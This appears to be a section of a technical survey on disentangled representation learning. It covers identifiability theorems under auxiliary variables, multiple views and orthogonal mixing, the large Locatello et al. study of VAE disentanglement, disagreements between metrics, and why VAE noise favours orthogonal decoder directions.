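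Wang and Jordan acknowledged the problem and uploaded a revised version in February 2022, with an additional assumption in Theorem 11. Ghosh and colleagues were not fully satisfied, because they found it unclear what the assumption would mean for the process that generates the data, or how far it could be tested. Identifiability theorems usually place their conditions on that process, whereas the new assumption restricts how the factors in two alternative representations may relate to each other.

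## Restricted generative models that admit only one answer

The impossibility theorem no longer applies when an added assumption rules out alternative models that mix the factors but fit the data equally well. If the assumption is true, a learner can find the factors without seeing their values. The assumption can involve a label for each observation, a second view of the same thing, or a limit on the mixing function.

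### A label for each observation

Suppose a glass factory cuts panes with two machines, one for the width and one for the height, and workers reset both every morning. Within a day, log width and log height are independent Gaussians. On Monday both have variance 1, so log area and log aspect ratio are independent too, as in the last section. On Tuesday log width has variance 4 and log height still has variance 1. The round cloud has become an ellipse, and log area and log aspect ratio now have a correlation of −0.6. Apart from order and scale, width and height are the only linear codes that are independent on both days. (The factory is an invented example.)

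The day serves here as an *auxiliary variable* $u$. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* lists a time stamp, a class label and the index of an environment as other examples. The usual assumption that the factors are independent gives way to independence for each value of $u$:

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u).$$

Khemakhem and colleagues built this into the *identifiable VAE*, which learns a different prior for each value of $u$. The mixing function can be any smooth function that turns different sets of factors into different pictures, but $u$ must change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. For $n$ Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, the theorem requires at least $2n + 1$ suitably different values of $u$, so the factory would need five days. The factors are then unique up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

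If the workers' resets change only the means, each day's cloud stays round and only its centre moves, so a rotation remains possible. The theorem then guarantees recovery of the factors only up to a linear map.

### Two views of the same thing

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* replaces the label with a second recording. Two instruments record the same factors, each through its own unknown mixing function, and random disturbances alter each factor separately between the two recordings. A classifier learns to tell genuine pairs of recordings from shuffled ones, which it can do well only by measuring how closely two recordings agree. Because each disturbance affects only one factor, the right measure is a sum with one term per factor, and codes that mix the factors generally can't reproduce it. If the disturbances vary enough, the factors are unique up to their order and a separate invertible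 transformation of each.

How precisely the factors can be identified depends on the shape of the disturbance, which differs between the two theorems by Zimmermann and colleagues from the first section. If the chance of a second view depends on its straight-line distance from the first, all directions count equally, so a rotation of the factors cannot be detected. Their stronger result, which leaves only permutations and sign flips undetermined, needs a distance that depends on the direction of the factor axes, such as the sum of the absolute differences.

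### Factors that push in perpendicular directions

The third route needs only single observations but restricts the mixing function. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* motivates one such restriction with the example of a room where several microphones record several people talking. The speakers presumably didn't choose their positions to suit the microphones or one another, so their influences on the recording should be unrelated.

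To make this precise, let $J_g$ be the Jacobian of the mixing function $g$. Its column $\partial g / \partial z_i$ gives the direction and speed at which the observation moves when only factor $i$ changes. *Independent mechanism analysis* (IMA) asks for columns that are perpendicular to one another, because independently chosen directions in a space with many dimensions usually are, nearly. It measures departures from this with a contrast:

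$$c(g, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log \Bigl\lVert \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}(z) \Bigr\rVert - \log \bigl|\det J_g(z)\bigr|.$$

The first term is the log volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns, and the second is the log volume of the slanted box that the columns span. Slanting a rectangular box without changing its side lengths can only shrink it, so the contrast is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal. With two factors, the contrast is $-\log|\sin\varphi|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the columns, which gives 0 at 90° and 0.35 at 45°. Reordering the factors or transforming each one separately does not change the contrast, since rescaling a column adds the same amount to both terms.

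Under some conditions, the contrast rules out the two best-known families of spurious solutions. The first is the Darmois construction, which produces independent codes from percentiles. Its first observation depends only on the first code, its second on the first two codes, and so on, so the Jacobian is triangular. If the columns were also orthogonal, the Jacobian would be diagonal, so each observation would depend on a single code and the observations would be independent. The contrast is therefore positive if at least two observations are dependent. The second family consists of the rotations in Gaussian coordinates that Locatello and colleagues used for their theorem. The proof that the contrast rules these out assumes that the true mixing function preserves all angles and that the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian factor with others.

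In experiments with 1,000 random mixing functions of two factors, every Darmois solution that a network learned had a contrast clearly above zero. Gresele and his colleagues also trained models with the contrast as a penalty, using five and seven factors. Most models fitted the data equally well with or without the penalty, but those trained with it had higher MCC. As the last section noted, these results do not yet establish full identifiability.

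Orthogonality can distinguish the glazier's factors, width and height, from the poster buyer's, area and aspect ratio. In a picture of a centred rectangle with slightly soft edges, width and height move different edges, so their Jacobian columns are almost orthogonal. For a rectangle twice as wide as it is high, the columns for area and aspect ratio meet at about 109°, which gives an IMA contrast of 0.06. Width and height therefore fit IMA better, even for the Gaussian rectangles, where independence could not distinguish the two pairs.

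The preference depends partly on how the panes are measured. If we replace the pictures with two gauges that measure log area and log aspect ratio, the columns for log width and log height are $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are orthogonal. If we then change the second gauge's units so that its readings triple, the columns become $(1, -3)$ and $(1, 3)$, which are not orthogonal. The columns for log area and log aspect ratio are still orthogonal, so area and aspect ratio are now the preferred factors, although the panes have not changed.

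### How much to forbid

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* compares three restrictions on the mixing function when the factors are independent. Conformal maps preserve every angle, so in a small region they act like a rotation with a change of scale. Orthogonal maps (those with zero IMA contrast) preserve the right angles between factor axes but may stretch the axes by different amounts. Volume-preserving maps preserve only volume. The table gives the number of equations each restriction imposes on the Jacobian at every point when there are three factors.

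| Mixing functions | Equations | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 5 | Yes, with at most one Gaussian factor |
| Orthogonal | 3 | Locally; the 2022 paper leaves the general case open |
| Volume-preserving | 1 | No |

Two conformal models of the same data differ by a conformal map of the factors. In three or more dimensions, Liouville's theorem limits these maps to combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale, with at most one inversion, which swaps the inside and outside of a sphere. Independence and non-Gaussianity exclude nearly all of these, leaving only shifts, a common change of scale, and changes to the order and signs of the factors. In two dimensions there are many more conformal maps, and the paper's main result for that case assumes that each factor lies in a bounded interval.

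Volume-preserving maps are more flexible, like an incompressible fluid that can be stirred in endless ways. The whirlpool from the last section is one example. The paper constructs similar alternative solutions for any sufficiently smooth distribution of the factors, and they exist even if the learner knows that distribution.

For orthogonal maps, the paper proves a weaker property. A gradual deformation of the true mixing function that leaves it unchanged near the boundary of the factors' range cannot keep both the Jacobian's columns orthogonal and the data distribution the same. This rules out whirlpools, but a rival mixing function that no gradual deformation reaches could still exist.

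Another restriction limits which observed variables each factor may affect. Suppose one microphone picks up a singer and a bass, a second the singer and the drums, and a third the bass and the drums. The singer is the only source that reaches both of the first two microphones, and the other pairs single out the bass and the drums in the same way. *Structural sparsity* requires that, for every factor, there is a set of observed variables that only that factor affects in full. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, prove that if a learner already has some invertible function of all the factors, this condition separates them, up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. The proof also requires that the factors are independent and that the learned model uses no more connections than the true one. The condition fails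 easily, for example when the overall lighting affects every pixel of a picture, because then no set of pixels can single out any other factor.

### A theorem without independence

In June 2026, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer extended the work on orthogonal maps with a new theorem in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They include orthogonal influence in the definition of a factor and allow factors to be statistically dependent. The theorem has four assumptions.

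1. The mixing function is invertible and *real-analytic*, so its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere.
2. Its Jacobian has orthogonal columns at every point. Dividing each column by its length gives a *frame*, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that point where each factor moves the observation. For two models of the same data, a matrix $R$ converts one frame into the other. $R$ must have no purely joint variation. In other words, if at some point all derivatives of $R$ with respect to single factors are zero, then all its mixed derivatives must be zero there as well.
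3. The mixing function stays regular at the ends of each factor's range. After every factor has become a percentile, the function must extend smoothly to 0 and 1. It may not run off to infinity there, and no factor may lose its effect.
4. Either the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or they fill a bounded region in which every combination of individually possible values occurs. (The second option is close to the independent support of the last section, and it makes the third assumption automatic.)

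The factors are then unique up to order and a separate invertible change of each. The proof uses the map $h$ from one model's factors to the other's. Because both models' Jacobians have orthogonal columns, the Jacobian of $h$ is $D_1^{-1} R D_2$, with $D_1$ and $D_2$ diagonal, so any mixing must come from $R$. When the factors are expressed as percentiles, $h$ maps a cube onto itself and sends faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along an edge, $R$ can therefore only swap or flip axes, and because it varies smoothly, it is constant along that edge. One edge for each factor meets at every corner, so $R$ doesn't change there when any single factor varies. By the second assumption, it doesn't change there when several factors vary together either. All derivatives of $R$ are therefore zero at the corner, and since $R$ is real-analytic, it is constant everywhere. In the version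 for independent factors, a fixed rotation may remain, which the limit on Gaussian factors is meant to remove, as in linear ICA.

The condition on joint variation matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Let the observations be two numbers $x$ and $y$ that cover the whole square from 0 to 1, and let one model use them as its factors. A rival model uses

$$u = x + 0.1 \sin(\pi x)\cos(\pi y)$$

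as its first factor. For the second, draw the curves that cross the contours of $u$ at right angles, and let $v$ be the height at which each curve leaves the left edge of the square. The rival's columns are orthogonal by construction, and every combination of $u$ and $v$ occurs. But $u$ mixes the original factors: at $x = 0.5$ it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as $y$ goes from 0 to 1. The two frames agree along the edges of the square and differ inside it, which is exactly what the condition forbids.

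However, the theorem states the condition for pairs of models, and its proof uses only the comparison between them. The condition forbids a class that contains both of these models but doesn't specify which to drop. Simon and colleagues argue that it is really a condition on each model by itself, since distinct factors should have no effects that they produce only jointly. That reading would favour $x$ and $y$ here, because their frame never turns.

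Their main experiment trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that learn a probability distribution, on data with three, six or nine factors that were either independent or dependent. Half of the flows had the IMA contrast as a penalty. Flows without the penalty fitted the data but failed to recover the factors. The penalised flows recovered them much better, often with a nearly perfect MCC, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Recovery was worse with nine factors, where training more often got stuck in solutions that folded the factor space onto itself. The simulated data satisfied the assumptions by design, so the experiment tests whether training can find the factors when the theorem applies. The penalty needs the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

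For images, Simon and colleagues instead removed a source of orthogonality from a VAE. A standard VAE adds independent noise to each code, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the decoder towards orthogonal columns. When they used a more flexible noise distribution, average DCI-D over ten runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites (images of simple shapes) and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes (rendered objects in a room). This supports their explanation, although the new noise distribution could also have changed training in other ways.

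### One Gaussian cloud, two orthogonal systems

A standard Gaussian in the plane makes a good test for these theorems. Its Cartesian coordinates $x$ and $y$ are independent. Its polar coordinates, the distance $r$ from the centre and the angle $\theta$, are independent as well, since the cloud looks the same in every direction. The mixing function for polar coordinates is $(r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta)$, with the columns

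$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial r} = (\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} = (-r\sin\theta,\; r\cos\theta).$$

The Jacobian columns for polar coordinates are orthogonal, with lengths 1 and $r$, and the determinant is $r$, so the contrast is $\log 1 + \log r - \log r = 0$. The contrast is also zero for Cartesian coordinates. Both systems fit the data perfectly with independent factors and orthogonal columns, but if the ground-truth factors are $x$ and $y$, an encoder that outputs $r$ and $\theta$ (from 0 to $2\pi$) has an MCC of only 0.35 and an R² of 0.24.

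The assumptions of the June theorem, in its version for independent factors, apply as follows:

| Assumption | $x$ and $y$ | $r$ and $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Holds | Holds |
| Orthogonal columns | Holds | Holds |
| No purely joint variation between the two | Holds | Holds |
| At most one Gaussian factor | Fails | Holds |
| Regular at the ends of the range | Fails | Fails |

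The third row holds because the frames already turn relative to each other when a single factor varies, so the condition never applies. Only the fourth row separates the systems, and, surprisingly, it excludes the Cartesian one. But this depends on how the factors are written. The theorem ignores separate changes to each factor, so $x$ and $y$ can be replaced by their percentiles, which are uniform rather than Gaussian. The Cartesian system then passes the fourth test too. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* concludes more generally that, for orthogonal maps, one has to exclude Gaussian *observations* and not just Gaussian factors. The same applies to any other rotationally symmetric distribution.

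The remaining assumption, the regularity condition, excludes both systems. The point goes to infinity as the percentile of $x$ or $r$ approaches 1, and the angle has no effect at $r = 0$. So no assumption gives a substantive reason to exclude only one system, and the theorem doesn't apply to this cloud.

In a bounded region, the assumptions can favour one coordinate system over another. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. If its positions cover a rectangular field, every combination of $x$ and $y$ occurs, and they regard those as the preferable factors. If the field is instead a quarter of a ring, between one and two metres from a corner post, every combination of $r$ and $\theta$ occurs and polar coordinates are regular, while the largest $x$ never occurs with the largest $y$. The same assumptions then favour polar coordinates, so the factors of the ball's position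 depend on the shape of the field.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

Some earlier theorems divide each observation into three blocks, such as three regions of a chest X-ray, and assume that the blocks are independent given the hidden factors. Real data rarely satisfy such an assumption exactly, and in September 2026 Li and colleagues examined what still holds when it fails. In their example, the hidden factor is the state of a patient's lung cancer. The disease may affect how deeply the patient breathes in, which changes several regions at once, so the regions remain dependent even among patients in the same state.

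If the blocks were independent in this sense, one could calculate from them a kind of infinite matrix whose eigenvalues belong to different values of the factors. The leftover dependence shifts these eigenvalues by at most $\kappa P$, where $P$ bounds the size of the disturbance and $\kappa \ge 1$ is the factor by which errors can grow. The eigenvalues stay distinguishable if the smallest gap between them is more than twice this shift. With a gap of 0.4 and $\kappa = 2$, for instance, $P$ must be below 0.1. The learner can then recover an invertible function of all the factors, free of the noise. This function may still mix the factors thoroughly, and separating them takes structural sparsity and independence as well. (The gap is easiest to picture for factors with finitely many values. For continuous factors the eigenvalues would normally run together, and it isn't obvious what gap would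 remain.)

For a larger disturbance, Li and colleagues bound the distance between the learned codes and the nearest invertible function of the true factors:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\kappa P + \hat\kappa \hat P}{c}.$$

The hats mark the same quantities for the learned model, and $c$ measures how strongly a difference in the factors shows up in the second block. The bound applies to the factors jointly, and Li and colleagues leave the approximate recovery of single factors to future work. Outside the exact regime, their theory therefore guarantees that the codes retain information about the factors, but not that the codes disentangle it. The scores in their simulations match this division. When the disturbance was small, their method had the highest MCC among the methods they compared. When it was larger, they reported R², and their method again scored highest.

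### Who vouches for the assumption?

The two Gaussian programs of the last section produce the same pictures, so a learner that minimises the IMA contrast will learn width and height for both. The second program sampled area and aspect ratio, so the learner fails to recover its factors despite a perfect fit and a contrast close to zero.

The main objection to this approach is that the assumption determines the factors, and the data often can't show whether they are the right ones. The data can sometimes refute the assumption. For example, if no codes are independent on every day of the week, the day can't be the right auxiliary variable. But a good fit is much weaker evidence that the assumption is right. When there are as many readings as factors, we can always treat the readings as the factors, and their columns are orthogonal whatever the data look like. Simon and colleagues use this example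 to show why orthogonality needs a second condition.

They also call orthogonality a "definitional criterion" for a meaningful concept, and don't claim that one can test it in a given data set. On that view, width and height are the factors of the rectangle pictures, whichever program made them. This is consistent, but it means the theorem proves only that at most one set of factors meets their definition. Someone with another definition can have an equally unique answer.

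The better reply is that people often know things about how the data were produced that they couldn't learn from the data alone. The factory's manager knows that workers reset the two machines separately. Someone who records a conversation knows that the speakers didn't arrange themselves around the microphones. Such knowledge can justify an assumption as well as most premises in science are justified. The theorem then lets us use a general fact about the process to recover the factor values for each observation. I therefore expect these methods to work best in laboratories and factories.

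The reply is weaker for face photographs, because nobody can identify one machine that sets the hairstyle and another that sets the expression.

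## Fourteen thousand trained models

By 2018 researchers had proposed several VAE training objectives for disentangling images, justifying them mainly by their higher disentanglement scores. None had a uniqueness theorem, so only experiments could show whether their inductive biases favour the listed factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models for their 2019 conference paper and raised the total to over 14,000 for the 2020 journal version.

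### Six objectives and fifty seeds

The study compared six objectives, all of which add some form of regularisation to an ordinary VAE.

- β-VAE multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by a number β. At β = 1 it is an ordinary VAE.
- AnnealedVAE limits how much information the codes can carry and gradually raises the limit, so that the network can learn one factor at a time.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the *total correlation* of the codes, which measures how far they are from being independent of one another. They estimate it in different ways.
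- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise the covariances between codes.

For each objective, Locatello and colleagues chose six regularisation strengths in advance (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 for β). They trained every combination of objective and strength with 50 random seeds on each of eight data sets, for a total of 14,400 models. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. All models had the same convolutional architecture and ten codes.

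Four of the data sets are dSprites and three variants of it, with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The others show cars (Cars3D), toys (SmallNORB), objects in a room (Shapes3D, also known as 3DShapes) and a robotic arm (MPI3D). The listed factors are independent and uniformly distributed, which should suit methods designed to find independent codes. The networks were trained without the factor values, which were used only for scoring.

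The journal version used seven scores, including MIG and DCI-D. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed while the others vary, then test how well a simple classifier identifies the fixed factor from the codes. The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how much the codes shift when other factors change. Modularity, like DCI-D, is high when each code depends on one factor, but it uses mutual information. SAP resembles MIG and compares the two codes that best predict each factor.

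### How much the seed matters

Regularisation made the noisy codes that the decoder receives during training less correlated. But people who use a VAE normally take the mean of each noisy code as the representation. With β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularisation made these means *more* correlated. DIP-VAE-I avoided the problem because its penalty applies to the means.

Locatello and colleagues tried to predict the disentanglement scores from the training settings. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance on average. Objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. A lucky run with a bad strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no objective was consistently best.

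These averages appear in both versions of the paper, but they fit only the seven data sets and six scores of 2019. The journal version's full table, which adds MPI3D and IRS, gives averages of 43% and 64%, so the seed's share falls to 36%. The share also varies a great deal between data sets, as these entries from the table show:

| Data set | DCI-D: objective | DCI-D: objective and strength | MIG: objective | MIG: objective and strength |
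|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 38% | 67% | 34% | 60% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 21% | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 79% | 21% | 57% |
| SmallNORB | 73% | 90% | 72% | 89% |

The seed accounts for 71% of the variance in MIG on Noisy-dSprites and 11% on SmallNORB. A small share doesn't mean training succeeded, since all 50 runs could have learned equally entangled codes.

### Choosing a model without labels

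The variation between runs would matter little if users could pick out the good runs. They can't use the scores for this, because computing them requires the factor values, and anyone with enough of those could train on them directly. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a model without labels for the new data.

They found no rule of thumb for the regularisation strength that held across data sets. They also checked whether quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error or the total correlation, predict the disentanglement scores. Some correlations appeared, but they formed no clear pattern.

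One could also tune the settings on a data set with labels and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, the researchers picked a seed, a score and a data set at random and found the objective and strength with the highest score. From the models already trained, they then took one with these settings but a different seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. Over 10,000 trials, the tuned settings did at least as well as the random model this often:

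| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Since ties count as successes, choosing at random would succeed slightly more than half the time. Tuning clearly helps if the data set and score stay the same. It still helps a little on a new data set, mainly between dSprites and its coloured variant, but knowing good settings doesn't help a user predict which seeds will turn out well. Changing only the score reduces the benefit of tuning almost as much as changing only the data set, so a setting that is good by one score is often unremarkable by another.

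### Why the scores disagree

Most of the scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites and on the variants with colours or *The Scream*, and less similarly on the other data sets. Modularity was the main exception, and IRS also agreed poorly with the rest. MIG and DCI-D were among the pairs that agreed best, but they could still conflict over individual models. Locatello and colleagues show two Shapes3D models that look about equally disentangled when one varies a single code at a time:

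| Model | MIG | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

By MIG the FactorVAE model is twice as good, while by DCI-D it is the worse of the two.

MIG, DCI-D, Modularity and SAP first estimate a matrix that records how strongly each factor is related to each code, then aggregate the matrix into a single number. They can differ at either step.

The effect of the rule is easy to see in an invented example. Suppose position and brightness each take ten values, from 0 to 9. One encoder stores position in two codes and brightness in a third. Another stores both factors in a single code, as ten times the position plus the brightness. If we give both rules the same matrix of mutual information, divided by each factor's entropy, the results are:

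| Encoder | MIG rule | DCI-D rule |
|---|---|---|
| Position in two codes, brightness in a third | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both factors in one code | 1 | 0 |

This is the difference between MIG and DCI-D that the first section described.

To separate the two steps on real models, Locatello and colleagues estimated the matrix in three ways and applied the rules from MIG, SAP, Modularity, DCI-D and DCI completeness to each estimate. The first estimate used the importances from *gradient-boosted trees*, which are predictors built from many small decision trees. The second used mutual information, and the third used the accuracy of a simple classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) that predicts a factor from a single code.

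When the matrix was fixed, the rules from MIG, SAP and completeness produced very similar rankings of the models, and the ranking from the DCI-D rule was less similar. This fits the invented example, since completeness, like MIG, measures whether each factor stays in one code. Changing the matrix while keeping the same rule often changed the ranking too, by an amount that depended on the data set. The rules from DCI-D and Modularity were more sensitive to the choice of matrix.

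The experiment also explains why, in their original forms, MIG agrees better with DCI-D than with SAP, even though MIG and SAP have similar rules. The difference comes from SAP's matrix, where the SVM finds many weak relations between factors and codes. Locatello and colleagues suspect these relations are spurious.

The matrices can even differ on which factors a model entangles most. For the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI-D, the tree-based matrix suggests that object colour and object size are the more entangled pair, while the mutual information matrix suggests camera angle and wall colour. Someone trying to fix the model would therefore target different factors depending on which matrix they used.

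Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI rule, ideally computed with both the trees and mutual information. Even this rule is less strict in practice than in the invented example. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) tested scores on artificial codes with known properties. DCI-D was above 0.5 for codes that mixed factors, as long as each factor was concentrated in few codes.

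Scores also vary with the number of labelled examples. In the 2020 study, they were stable with 10,000 examples and much less stable with 100. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI-D, MIG and R² need about 500 samples to be reliable, whereas MCC was reliable even with small samples.

### Learning from a hundred labels

Supporters had argued that disentanglement would let later systems learn from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the listed factors from the codes. They divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a ratio near 1 means that classifiers trained on 100 examples were almost as accurate as those trained on 10,000.

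Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where boosted trees learned more efficiently from models with high DCI-D or MIG. However, a high ratio does not always indicate efficient learning. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios because their codes were nearly useless, so extra labels hardly helped.

Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D. This might not be a benefit of disentanglement, because some of the scores may partly measure how much information the codes contain.

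This is weak evidence against the usefulness of disentanglement in general, because few of the models were well disentangled and the test covered only one kind of task. The journal version cites other work that found benefits for fairness and for reasoning about visual patterns.

### Non-identifiability or poor training

*Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019), a summary for Google's research blog, calls the results consistent with the impossibility theorem. If many codes fit the data equally well, random choices in training can decide which one a network learns, and the scores will vary between seeds. But scores would also vary if a single best solution existed and some runs got stuck before reaching it.

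In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) add that the scores themselves cause some of the variation, because they penalise valid factorisations that the benchmark's makers didn't choose. For example, a model that represents colour as hue and saturation is penalised if the benchmark uses red, green and blue.

Comparing the 50 runs of a single setting would be a good way to separate non-identifiability from poor training. Poor training would be the more likely cause if the runs with low disentanglement scores also fitted the data worse, while an equally good fit would suggest non-identifiability. The weak relation between training quantities and scores is some evidence for non-identifiability, but it is harder to interpret if it pools different regularisation strengths. A larger β makes reconstructions worse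 by design and may also improve disentanglement, which could hide a relation within each setting.

*From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) gives stronger evidence. They trained normalizing flows on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and counted the features that reappeared when they changed the random seed. None reappeared in ordinary flows, but up to 150 did when training included the IMA contrast, a penalty that favours orthogonal Jacobian columns. Tuned variants of β-VAE reproduced at most 16.

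The penalty rules out most rotations of the codes, which all fit equally well in an ordinary flow with a Gaussian prior. If poor training were the whole explanation, an extra constraint would be unlikely to help this much, although the penalty might also make training easier. The result concerns flows, so it doesn't show how much of the variation in the 2020 study has the same cause. It also doesn't show that the 150 features are the right factors. Galperin and Köthe aim only for features that reappear, because nobody knows the true process behind natural photographs.

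In the 2020 study, the six objectives did not reliably recover the listed factors at the settings tested, and the researchers found no dependable way to pick the successful runs without labels. This conclusion is narrower than the study's theorem might suggest. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only images, most of them synthetic, and only convolutional networks with ten codes. A different architecture or a wider range of regularization strengths might have done better.

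The seed's effect also varies in later results. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that DCI scores for β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 when only the seed changed. For FactorVAE on 3DShapes, the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.031.

### Attempts to solve the selection problem

Duan and colleagues claimed in 2019 that reliable selection without labels was possible after all. Their method, *unsupervised disentanglement ranking* (UDR), ranks models higher when their codes match those of other runs. They assumed that disentangled VAEs resemble one another, while VAEs can be entangled in many different ways.

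They tested UDR on models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four scores that use labels, or 0.60 when UDR compared models across all settings. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. Even five comparisons per model gave a useful ranking.

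UDR seems better at choosing settings than at choosing runs. Duan and colleagues warn that it cannot detect a single disentangled model among entangled ones, because no other model resembles it. When UDR compares only runs with the same settings, each run's score also moves towards the group's average. UDR often ranks models that learn only some of the factors above models that learn them all. If every run converged on the same entangled codes, UDR would presumably give them all high scores.

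Researchers continued to describe the problem as unsolved. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) called it open and proposed another method. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR to choose training settings, but noted that there still seemed to be no way to tell good seeds from bad ones without labels. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (December 2025) avoided the problem by tuning its models with the ground-truth factors, choosing its β-VAE and FactorVAE models by MIG, for instance. This allows a fair comparison of what each method can achieve, but it doesn't help someone who has no labels.

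Another approach is to make the runs agree, leaving less to choose between. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, including Locatello, show that if the decoders nearly preserve distances, the codes of two perfectly trained autoencoders differ by little more than a rotation, a reflection and a shift. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation if the codes have suitable non-Gaussian components. The usual benchmarks have uniformly distributed factors, which are non-Gaussian, so this should help. On several synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA was competitive with some of the best specialised models.

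This suggests that some of the variation between seeds may have been a leftover rotation that a much older algorithm could have removed. But agreement between runs does not guarantee that they found the listed factors. To guarantee that, Nelson and colleagues need a similar assumption about how the data was generated, which users can't check directly without the factors.

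## Image benchmarks whose factors were chosen by their makers

Some of the 14,000 models scored well despite being trained without any factor values. The DIP-VAE-I model in the last section, for instance, had a DCI-D of 0.94 on Shapes3D. The impossibility theorem gives no reason to expect this. Chance alone can't explain the good runs, even though scores vary between random seeds, because a random rotation would almost never align ten codes with the listed factors. Something about VAEs or the images must favour those factors.

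### Independent noise and perpendicular directions

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) traced part of the answer to the independent noise that a standard VAE adds to each code. The encoder sets the amount of noise for each code and picture, and in principle it could also correlate the noise between codes. Rolínek and colleagues assume that people chose independent noise mainly for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in their title.

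Rotating the codes as in the first section, and reversing the rotation in the decoder, would leave the training loss unchanged if the encoder could produce correlated noise. But the encoder's noise is independent across codes. Suppose the noise is small in one code and large in another, so that it forms an ellipse parallel to the axes. A 45° rotation would tilt the ellipse. The encoder can't produce tilted noise, so it has to use some other noise, which usually makes the reconstructions worse.

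The derivation has four steps.

1. Near a given picture, treat the decoder as linear. Let $v_j$ be the change in the output per unit of code $j$, which is a column of the decoder's Jacobian. Independent noise with variances $\sigma_j^2$ then adds an expected squared error of $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \lVert v_j \rVert^2$.
2. The network can't simply remove the noise, because the penalty for departing from the prior contains the term $-\sum_j \log \sigma_j^2$, which grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Rolínek and colleagues hold this term fixed, like a budget of precision, and so fix the product of the variances.
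3. The best use of the budget is to give more precision to codes with larger effects, until every code contributes the same error. For two codes whose variances multiply to 1, the total error is then $2\lVert v_1 \rVert \lVert v_2 \rVert$.
4. Rotating the codes changes the lengths of the columns but not the area that they span. As with the IMA contrast, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular, and so is the error.

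Their example is a decoder that turns two codes $(x, y)$ into the three numbers $(4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$. The columns of its matrix have squared lengths of 50 and 3, so the smallest possible error with these columns is $2\sqrt{150} \approx 24.5$. After a 45° rotation the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the error more than doubles to 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, and a turn of about 5° corrects this and lowers the error to 23.2. A VAE in effect includes a mild version of the IMA penalty.

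The derivation assumes that each code either carries precise information or is almost pure noise that has no effect on the decoder's output. In the experiments, the simplified penalty that follows from this assumption stayed within 3% of the real one for at least the last 90% of training.

The outcome resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the axes of a data set so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Because a neural decoder is nonlinear, a VAE does something similar separately around each picture. The 2019 proof shows only that the columns become orthogonal. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proved that, for linear networks and a simplified loss, the codes also line up with the principal components.

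This mechanism can't distinguish between two directions that affect the picture equally. If two perpendicular columns have the same length, they stay perpendicular after any rotation, and the error stays the same. In the rectangle example from the earlier sections, coding log area and log aspect ratio instead of log width and log height raises the error from noise by about 6% for a centred rectangle twice as wide as it is high, but makes no difference for a square. A VAE therefore has a slight bias towards width and height, whichever program drew the pictures.

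Rolínek and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing an ordinary β-VAE with one whose encoder could produce correlated noise, and with a plain autoencoder, which adds no noise. They used dSprites and two artificial data sets, in which a linear or a nonlinear function turned points in a square into longer lists of numbers. The scores below use a variant of MIG.

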